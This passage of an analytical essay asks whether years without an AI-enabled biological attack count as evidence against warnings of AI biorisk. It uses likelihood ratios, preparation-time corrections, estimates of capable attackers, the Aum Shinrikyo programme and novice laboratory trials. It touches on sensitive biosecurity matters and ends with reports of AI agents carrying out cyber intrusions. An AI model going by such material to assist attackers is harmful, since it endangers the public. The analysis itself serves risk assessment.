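- The forecasts are for 2028. Applying them to the years since March 2023 is a simplification, and it again favours the sceptic, because it assumes the higher risk was there from the start.

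The condition for the higher figure has already been met. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that language models have passed the virology threshold, which its median respondent had not expected until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025.

The follow-up survey suggests that experts do not now put the risk at 1.5% a year. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that some time after August 2025 the institute asked 77 people about a nearly identical event. By then o3 had passed the threshold, but the median forecast was still 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, so this doesn't show that the first group changed its mind. Still, the 1.5% is best read as a serious warning that some experts would endorse, not as a current consensus.

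### The worked example

Someone who is undecided between a baseline of 0.003 events a year (the survey's 0.3%) and some higher rate starts by giving each a 50% probability. The table shows what those probabilities should be after 3.7 years without an event.

| Claimed rate per year | Source of the number | Chance of no event in 3.7 years | Likelihood ratio against the baseline | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
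|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illustration | 2.5% | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 16% | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 69% | 0.70 | 41% |
| 0.015 | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert if models match top virologists | 95% | 0.96 | 49% |

The absence of attacks over 3.7 years is substantial evidence against the claim of one attack every two years. Even someone who had been 90% sure of that claim should now be only about 59% sure. The absence is very weak evidence against the claim of a fivefold rise to 1.5% a year, because the chance of seeing no attacks in that period is 99% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

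The baseline for the first three rows ought to be higher than 0.003, because those rows cover attacks that kill 100 or more people, which should be more common than epidemics that kill 100,000. A higher baseline makes little difference to the strongest claims. With a baseline of 0.025 a year, belief in the 0.5 claim falls to 15% instead of 14%.

GovAI's rates for a lone attacker, 0.15% and 1.0% a year, are a second published pair for checking the last row. They give a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so someone who started at 50% would again finish at 49%.

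A quiet record also can't show whether safeguards are working or unnecessary. The median expert in the first survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had measures against users tricking their models and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those safeguards would cut a very serious risk to about a third, but they would raise the chance of 3.7 quiet years only from 95% to 99%.

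### Why rare and very large attacks escape the test

The likelihood ratio depends on the difference between two rates, while warnings often sound alarming because of how many times larger one rate is than the other. A fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year adds only about one event every 83 years, so a few years without an attack can do little to confirm or refute it.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how many people an attack would kill. An attack every two years that killed 100 people would mean 50 expected deaths a year. GovAI's estimate rises by 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies well over a million deaths per epidemic. The absence of attacks is strong evidence against the first claim but hardly any against GovAI's, which involves about 240 times as many expected deaths. It therefore gives little reason to relax about AI and biology in general.

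The absence of past attacks is no evidence about the risk of an attack that would leave no survivors, because anyone alive to check would find that none had happened, however high the risk had been. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It does not arise for the events in the surveys, since an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave more than 99.99% of the world's population alive to notice it.

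### The sceptic's rejoinder

A sceptic can fairly object that this is too convenient. If almost four years without an attack cannot count against a claim, the people making it can't cite the fact that it hasn't been disproved as support, and must give some other reason to believe it.

A single epidemic of the relevant kind would multiply the odds in favour of 1.5% over 0.3% by nearly five, but nobody wants to wait for one to test the claim. Support for it therefore has to come from evidence about the steps that lead to an attack, gathered with the kind of controlled tests that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for. In 2024, that paper found the existing studies nascent and often speculative or limited in their methods.

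Trials with novices in real laboratories come closest to that standard. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of novices using only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

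The absence of attacks should change a risk estimate far less than an eight-week trial changed the forecasters' estimates. Someone who considers annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely has an average estimate of 0.9%, and 3.7 years without an attack should lower it to 0.89%.

They also stated in advance which results would raise their estimate. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. They predicted lower success rates for novices with AI, 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. People who warn about the risk would therefore have real support for a higher estimate if a trial in 2026 or 2027 found a success rate of 25%, and a much weaker case if it found another rate near 5%. Either result could come long before the attack record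 is long enough to be useful.

Trials with trained people are also evidence, though the existing ones are hard to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of Anthropic's own trials, in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores on written protocols 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. Outsiders cannot repeat the trials, and someone with a better protocol would still be far from having a finished weapon.

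Expert opinion is weaker support than either kind of trial. The forecasters in these surveys expected success on the virology test at least five years too late, then expected practical help for novices too soon. Because these errors are in opposite directions, no simple correction would fix their estimates. Virologists predicted the Active Site results least accurately and superforecasters most accurately, but the groups were small enough that this could be partly luck.

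### Nobody can check the baseline

Every ratio above also needs a lower rate to compare with, and the sceptic has no firmer evidence for that rate. Anterola and colleagues contrast biology with cybercrime, where forecasters can check an estimate against breach reports and correct it. For sophisticated biological attacks, they call the modern base rate "effectively zero". Researchers can ask experts how likely an imaginary attacker would be to succeed, and careful questioning can make the answers more consistent, but there are no outcomes to test them against.

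Even a long record without an attack puts only a loose limit on the annual risk. There was no confirmed mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor in the 120 years to 2020, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 divided by 120, or 2.5% a year, which is higher than every rate the surveys produced. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant, even though biology changed greatly over that period.

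Including accidents adds one event, the 1977 Russian flu. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* describes it as the one historical pandemic widely accepted to have come from research gone wrong, most likely a clinical trial, with an estimated 700,000 deaths. One event in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War (a period chosen here for illustration) gives a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 7% a year. The institute's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are both within that interval.

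Estimates vary widely because there is so little evidence to constrain them. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The second figure is 200 times the first, but 3.7 years without an attack are almost as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one (a likelihood ratio of 0.96). The record also cannot show whether AI has changed the risk, because a risk that had always been 1.5% a year would look the same since 2023 as one that AI had just raised from 0.3% to 1.5%.

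## Decide when the clock started and allow for preparation time

The calculation for zero attacks started the clock in March 2023 and assumed attackers could act on AI's help immediately. But AI may not have been much use to an attacker until later, and even someone who got real help from it would have needed time to make a weapon.

### Three candidate start dates

The earliest plausible date to start the clock is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That date suits a test of the claim that chatbots were already dangerous then. But GPT-4's availability doesn't show that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from a search engine.

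By mid-2025 the developers were less sure that their models were harmless. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies called the safeguards a precaution. They could no longer rule out that the models could help a novice make a weapon, though they had not shown that the models could do so.

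The latest start date is 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model still could not replace the few world-class experts a team would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

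These dates give 3.7, 1.4 and 0.5 years of observation up to early December 2026. The dates also apply to different people. The mid-2025 precautions were mainly about people with a basic scientific education who might make a known weapon, while the 2026 statement is about teams with money and expertise.

For most attackers, the 2026 clock may not have started. Only a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 routes risky biology requests to an older model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state might get the unsafeguarded model with a determined attempt, for instance by stealing it. Anyone without that kind of access has had no time to use it, rather than half a year.

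Taking the start date from the warning itself prevents people who issued warnings from later picking whichever date excuses them. Someone who said in 2023 that existing chatbots had made attacks much easier has to explain the absence of attacks over all 3.7 years. Brent and McKelvey based their claim on three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so the relevant period for their claim is about two years.

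### Has the clock started for novices?

Much of the case for starting the clock early comes from exams. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover carrying out laboratory methods and working out why experiments fail. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions include images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Anthropic reports that experts score 22% on average and Mythos 5 scores 56%.

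A high score on a written test shows that a model can answer a well-framed question. No written test measures everything a novice in a laboratory has to do, which includes noticing that something has gone wrong, describing it, judging whether the model's answer makes sense, and carrying it out by hand.

The Active Site trial came much closer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

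Participants in both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to do it or which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

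Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. They also succeeded at this about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

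Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered their chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial doesn't rule out that the clock had started by mid-2025. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if AI had made novices ten times as likely to succeed.

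Even if the attack rate rose by as much as the top of the 1.4-fold estimate's interval, it would go from 0.3% to only about 0.8% a year. That change is too small to detect from a few years without an attack.

The trial may overstate what novices could do alone, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. It may also understate what AI could do for a more practised user, because the participants had four hours of training with language models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

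The trial also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security, and the trial partly supports them. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to grow cells, yet more than half of the people without AI or a mentor grew them successfully. But if people can learn such skills without AI, the barrier was already lower than many had assumed, and its weakness is not evidence of uplift from AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

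The models were least reliable on work that required exact design. They often gave wrong answers, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group.

Newer models may do better. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in 2026, but on paper and mostly with trained people. In one trial, five teams of three, each including a biologist with a PhD, used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. They reported the most help with delivery and the least with acquisition and production. If those reports are right, AI may be weakening one of the two obstacles Mauroni stresses, dispersal, more than the other, acquisition. But the teams were rating their own uplift, and Anthropic could not test whether any of the designs would work.

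Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with a known weapon, but says it is hard to be fully confident about this. It says that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability. None of this establishes when the clock started for novices. We can say only that, since mid-2025, developers have been unwilling to rule out that it has started.

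### How long Aum Shinrikyo took

An attacker who gets useful help still has to do the work. The best-documented case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed its biological programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), largely from interviews with former members, some on death row.

In autumn 1989 the cult's leaders were planning to kill a lawyer who had been investigating them. Shoko Asahara, the founder, asked what the strongest poison was, and a follower told him it was botulinum toxin. The cult had none, so its members killed the lawyer, his wife and his baby son by other means.

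The following February the cult ran 25 candidates for parliament, and all of them lost. As Danzig and colleagues recount, Asahara then ordered four followers to obtain the bacterium that makes the toxin. Within months the cult was spraying its product from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

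Police arrested three of the cult's leaders that autumn over a fraudulent land purchase. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. The police did not know about these facilities. The biological programme resumed in 1992, this time with anthrax.

In the summer of 1993, the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its eight-storey building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Residents made 118 complaints about the smell on 1 July alone. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi and colleagues, 2004), environmental officials sampled the fluid running down the outside wall and refrigerated it. The cult agreed to stop and moved out. The public did not learn what the mist was until May 1996, almost three years later, when Asahara appeared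 in court.

Nobody tested the remaining sample for bacteria until 1999. It contained a strain of anthrax that vets use to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. A survey of doctors at 39 local clinics and hospitals that year found no cases of anthrax.

The cult returned to botulinum toxin in 1993 and used small amounts against individuals and in a subway station, again without effect. By then it was also making chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 for treatment. The arrests that followed ended its biological and chemical weapons programmes.

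The cult took a few months to get from its decision to its first release, but in more than five years it never achieved a release that could have killed large numbers of people. The longer preparation time matters more here because the argument from absence is about mass-casualty attacks. Fox News quotes the study's general lesson: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error".

Preparation took about as long in two other cases. Aum was already building facilities for chemical weapons in autumn 1990, more than four years before the subway attack. The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk took five years.

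Neither is a close match for someone working with a chatbot. A more serious problem is that no private group is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack, so there are no completed preparation times from which to calculate an average. The two-year average used below is therefore an illustration. It is shorter than any of these three cases, which favours the sceptic's argument.

### The correction

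Suppose that new attackers begin at a constant rate from the start date, and that their preparation takes τ (tau) years on average. The simplest assumption is that an attacker who is still preparing has the same chance of finishing in any given month. Preparation times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that an attacker who began t years ago has finished is 1 − e^(−t/τ). If τ is two years, 39% of attackers will have finished within one year of beginning and 63% within two.

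An attacker who began in the first week of the period has had nearly all of it to finish in, while one who began last week has had almost no time. Adding up the chances for every possible starting day over T years gives the effective exposure:

**Effective exposure = T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))**

For T = 3.7 and τ = 2, the term in brackets is 0.84. Multiplying it by two gives 1.69, and subtracting that from 3.7 leaves about 2.0 years.

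Effective exposure replaces T in the likelihood ratio, which becomes e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀) × effective exposure). The delay applies only to the extra attacks that AI is supposed to have caused. Attackers who would have acted without AI were already at different stages of their work when the clock started, so the baseline rate stays the same throughout.

The table applies the correction to the claim of one attack every two years. As before, the reader starts at 50% and compares the claim with a baseline of 0.003 attacks a year.

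| Clock starts | Years observed | Effective exposure if τ = 2 | Belief with no preparation time | Belief if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 14% | 27% |
| Mid-2025 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 33% | 45% |
| Mid-2026 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 44% | 49% |

If the clock started in March 2023, the absence of attacks is still real evidence against the claim, though much weaker than it first seemed. If it started in mid-2025, the absence is weak evidence. If it started in mid-2026, half a year of observation counts as about three weeks, and the absence is almost no evidence.

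The rule of three, which divides 3 by the effective exposure, shows the same pattern. If the clock started in March 2023, the record can rule out only rates above about 1.5 extra attacks a year. That threshold rises to seven or eight if the clock started in mid-2025, and to about fifty if it started in mid-2026.

Allowing for preparation time hardly affects more modest claims. Belief in a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% stays at 49% with or without the allowance. Only people who predicted frequent attacks need to cite preparation time to explain why none have happened.

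The exponential assumption probably still overstates the exposure. It implies that more than a fifth of attackers would finish within six months, which seems fast for this kind of work. If every attacker needed exactly two years, the effective exposure would be 1.7 years from the first start date and zero from the other two. The exposure would also be lower if attackers took up AI gradually, because more of them would have started recently.

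### Where the preparation reply runs out

The reply is right that attacks take time, but AI may shorten that time. Anthropic ran an exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

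That saves a lot of time, but only on planning. Suppose a two-year project has 500 working days and planning takes 72 of them. Cutting planning to two days would shorten the project by 14% and raise the effective exposure since mid-2025 only from 0.39 to 0.44 years. The physical work would still take most of the time. In the novice trial, growing cells was the only task that the AI group completed significantly sooner.

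AI might save more time for a group like Aum. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's inner circle did most of the work themselves, which kept the programme secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. The head of the biological programme had trained with viruses, not bacteria. At the launch of the study's first edition in 2011, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A group that can ask a language model has less need to risk recruiting outsiders, though the trial gives reason to doubt that a model can teach that hands-on feel.

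If AI cut the average preparation time to six months, the effective exposure since mid-2025 would be 0.9 years instead of 0.4. The more someone claims that AI speeds up the work, the less they can use preparation time to explain the absence of attacks, because they can't also assume that attackers will need as long as Aum did.

The formula also assumes that everyone AI helps starts from nothing on the start date, but some projects may already have been under way. A group that had been stuck since 2021, for example, could have taken its problem to GPT-4 in 2023. If AI mainly helps such groups past an obstacle late in their work, the attack rate would rise almost immediately and nearly all of the 3.7 years would count.

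The correction for preparation time therefore applies in full only to people who would not have started without AI. It is a good defence of the claim that AI creates new attackers, but it does little to support the claim that AI helps existing attackers who would otherwise fail. If AI does some of both, the effective exposure since March 2023 is between 2.0 and 3.7 years. The probability assigned to a rate of one attack every two years would then be between 14% and 27%.

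The reply also fails if its defenders keep raising the assumed preparation time to explain why there has still been no attack. With the mid-2025 start date and an average preparation time of two years, the effective exposure will have risen from 0.4 to about 1.8 years by December 2028. If there is still no attack by then, the absence will be much stronger evidence than it is now. To keep the exposure at 0.4 years, someone defending the claim would have to raise the average preparation time to about 13 years. But if an attack still takes 13 years to prepare with AI's help, AI has not made attacks much easier.

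Restarting the clock with every new model has the same effect. A better model starts a new clock for whatever help it adds, but the clocks for earlier models keep running. Someone who said the 2025 models were enough for an attack cannot ignore the time since then just because the 2026 models are better.

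## Estimate how many people would try

Preparation time can explain the absence of attacks only if somebody is preparing one. The few-attackers reply is that probably nobody is. To see how far that reply goes, we can break the attack rate into three factors:

**Attack rate = capable people × share of them who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Warnings about AI mostly concern the number of capable people and their chance of success, while reassurance about bioterrorism mostly concerns the share who try. The attack rate is the product of these three factors, so it can stay low if any one of them is tiny, even if the other two are large.

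### Two counts of capable people

Olvera gives two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse a virus's genome. Each expert started with a large group of biologists and excluded those who lacked something an attacker would need.

Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 people in US universities: 40,000 life sciences faculty and 60,000 doctoral students. He assumed that about 75% can do the basic genetic work, that 20–30% of those have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of that group could work out the method themselves. He estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people, although his percentages multiply to between 5,000 and 7,500. Including the private sector could multiply his figure by 1.5 to 3.

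Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and PhDs in industry, and narrowed them to 40 to 70. He assumed that one person in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take.

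The two experts disagreed about how hard it is to produce a live virus and about whether colleagues would notice someone working in the laboratory at night. The second disagreement affects the totals more, because Sharkey's estimate doesn't exclude people who lack unsupervised access. Applying Montague's filter of one in a hundred to it would leave 60 to 100 people, close to Montague's own figure.

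AI could spread know-how, but it can't provide an unsupervised laboratory. If a language model taught the missing step to everyone in Montague's starting group, his estimate would rise only to between 400 and 700. AI could make hundreds of thousands of people capable only if many of them worked in laboratories they had set up outside existing institutions.

### From capable people to a yearly risk

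In a model for GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, would start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out state programmes, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so it covers only part of the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

Righetti divided people who could afford the equipment into three groups. The table shows his central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes them. "STEM graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

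| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also get past practical obstacles, including detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

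The changes apply once AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it must enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. It must also help STEM graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives the expected number of releases per year. Righetti assumed that one release in five would become an epidemic. The central estimates then give an annual epidemic risk of about 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. His simulations, which draw each input from a range of values, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

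AI raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold, but raises the risk only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less inclined to try. On the central estimates, PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and only about a fifth with it.

For trained biologists, GovAI's figures are close to Sharkey's. They imply about 22,000 capable PhDs worldwide, or roughly 6,000 in the United States by Righetti's own scaling. Montague would object to the assumption that two thirds of skilled PhDs could overcome the practical obstacles, because he thinks only one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough.

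The share who try is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has a count of people who would start an epidemic if they could. Righetti judged from past cases of bioterrorism that about two people with STEM degrees might have chosen an epidemic agent over 30 years, which he converted to a rate of 0.01 per million people per year. For comparison, the rate for known plots against US presidents was about 0.1 per million. His figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. Some experts in his survey gave rates as high as 100 per million for PhDs, but he suspected that they had misunderstood the question.

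The final estimate is therefore uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13% for the annual risk with AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. GovAI gives these figures on its summary page. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti's estimates is only modest support, because they had read those estimates before giving their own.

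It is also unclear whether AI has passed the laboratory test. In the Active Site trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. Newer models might give them one. Even so, the higher estimate is a forecast of what would happen if AI passed both tests, not of today's risk.

Many people may also give up too soon to succeed. Righetti assumed that of the people who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In his expert survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would therefore have to help people succeed within their first few months.

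### Why so few people try

Part of the explanation is that biological weapons serve few purposes well. They are hard to time and aim, and Olvera points out that attackers would also have trouble protecting their own side, because a vaccination programme is hard to hide. According to GovAI, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person.

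Easier weapons can also kill more people than biological ones. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a US government biological weapons researcher.

Research on terrorism supports the same conclusion. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that terrorists have historically favoured accessible and reliable technologies. They accept that language models can make some terrorist activities easier and more efficient, but find limited evidence that the models significantly improve terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. Similarly, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expect extremists to use commercial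 and open-source AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The two articles are not fully independent, because Byman and Subrahmanian quote Glazzard and colleagues' complaint that many claims rest on speculative worst cases.

Armed groups' use of AI so far fits this view. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved biological weapons. The group was willing to learn a new technology, but used it to improve weapons it already had.

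A preference for reliable weapons would protect us less if AI made biological weapons more reliable. GovAI's model accounts for this by doubling the share of STEM graduates who try once AI can help them. Broekaert and Clarke studied Islamic State's use of AI and conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. On that view, most terrorists would go on as before, but a rare exception could do far more damage.

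The usual reasons for avoiding biological weapons don't apply to everyone. GovAI notes that lone attackers may have few people they want to spare, and that some doomsday cults and other extremists might welcome mass death. An unprecedented method could even appeal to someone who wants attention. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft at once on 11 September 2001 because it was so large and complex, but they went ahead with it.

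### Would newly capable people be more dangerous?

Amodei expects people who gain the ability from AI to be less restrained than trained biologists. Transformer quotes him as saying that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." If he is right, a larger share of the newly capable people might try.

GovAI assumes the opposite. It assumes that before AI, STEM graduates try at a tenth of the rate of PhDs, and everyone else at a thirtieth. It reasons that trained people are more likely to think of a biological attack and to expect it to work. Most of the experts and superforecasters in GovAI's survey also expected PhDs to be much more likely to try.

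The disagreement greatly affects the estimated risk. If AI made the people in GovAI's model capable as before, but they all tried at the PhDs' rate of 0.3 per million, the annual risk of an epidemic would be about 7% instead of about 1%. Amodei gives no figure, but if he is right about motive, GovAI's central estimate is probably too low.

The historical record doesn't settle the matter. Carus found that everyone who made a victim ill had at least some scientific or medical training. This may be because trained people were more willing to attack, or because untrained people were just as willing but unable to succeed. Failed attempts by untrained people would help distinguish these explanations. Carus confirmed few cases of serious interest from anyone, which slightly favours GovAI's view, although people who only thought about an attack would rarely have left evidence.

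### Attempts tell more than successes

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether we count attempts or successful attacks. Suppose 10,000 people were capable before AI, one in a million of them tried each year, and one attempt in ten succeeded. Suppose AI then raises the number of capable people to 1,000,000 and changes nothing else.

| | Without AI's effect | With AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
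| Capable people | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Successes per year | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no success in 3.7 years | 99.6% | 69% |
| Chance of no attempt in 3.7 years | 96% | 2.5% |

If AI had made a hundred times as many people capable of an attack, 3.7 years without a successful one would be unremarkable, but 3.7 years without an attempt would be very surprising. Someone who began undecided about whether AI had done this should put the probability at 41% after learning only that no attack had succeeded, and at 2.5% after learning that nobody had tried.

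In this example, there are ten attempts for every success, so one year without an attempt provides as much evidence as ten years without a success. Preparation time also matters less for attempts, because police could discover one in its first month, long before the attacker was ready to release anything.

The advantage depends on somebody noticing the attempts. The public record can't establish that there have been no attempts, so nobody can yet claim the 2.5%.

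GovAI's figures give a similar but less dramatic result. Its rates apply to people who could succeed. If everyone in the three groups tried at those rates, capable or not, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month working on an epidemic weapon without AI, and about 5.2 with it. On GovAI's assumptions about perseverance, 8% of them would keep going for a year, or about one person every five years without AI and two every five years with it.

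The chance of 3.7 years without anyone that persistent is about 46% without AI's effect and 21% with it. Learning that there had been no such person would lower an undecided reader's belief in GovAI's AI scenario to 32%, compared with 49% after learning only that there had been no epidemic. These figures are rough, and people with little hope of success may be less likely to start. Still, the figures suggest that investigators could learn far more by looking for long-running failed projects than from the lack of an epidemic.

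### Fewer attackers also means less risk

In the invented example, one capable person in a million tries each year, a higher rate than any of GovAI's. The next table uses the same million capable people and one-in-ten chance of success, but with lower rates of attempts.

| Share who try each year | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Chance of no attempt in 3.7 years | Chance of no success in 3.7 years |
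|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 69% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.001 | 96% | 99.6% |

If only one capable person in 100 million tries each year, the absence of attacks is almost no evidence about whether AI has created a million capable people. But successful attacks would then also happen only once every thousand years on average. Anyone who explains the absence of attacks by the scarcity of attackers has to use the same low rate when estimating the risk.

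Amodei worries, in a passage Transformer quotes, that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious people who would use such an ability. If there are that many, he can't also explain a long absence of attacks by saying that almost nobody wants to attack. He can still say that AI has not yet given those people the ability, or that they have not had time to use it. Both explanations will weaken if capable models become widely available and years pass without an attempt.

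If Olvera and Mauroni are right that people who want to kill have better options, we should expect few biological attacks whether or not AI can help with them. The absence of attacks would then give sceptics no reason to think the models are harmless.

A lower risk can still be serious, because an epidemic could kill so many people. GovAI's AI scenario implies about 14,000 expected deaths a year. If a tenth as many people tried, the figure would still be about 1,400.

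The share of people who try may also change. GovAI points out that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the later attackers had no link to a group. A widely reported biological attack could inspire imitators in the same way. However, Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. We could infer little from the quiet years before a new wave about how many people would try once it began.

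### The contrast with cyberattacks

Cybercrime shows what happens when AI becomes available in a field that already has many motivated attackers. Batalis told Transformer that researchers have a "huge sample size" of successful and failed cyberattacks to study. Criminals can make money from cyberattacks, states can use them to spy, and an attacker who fails against one target can try another the same day.

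AI misuse became visible quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out cyberattacks with considerable autonomy. By September 2026, the company reported that this practice had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, including a Russian espionage operation, financially motivated criminals and a politically motivated hacker using stolen credentials.

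These operations had real victims, so the evidence of harm does not depend on forecasts or exam scores. The Russian operation planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A suspected member of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in one part of that operation, which lasted about 34 hours. By Anthropic's own assessment, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier.

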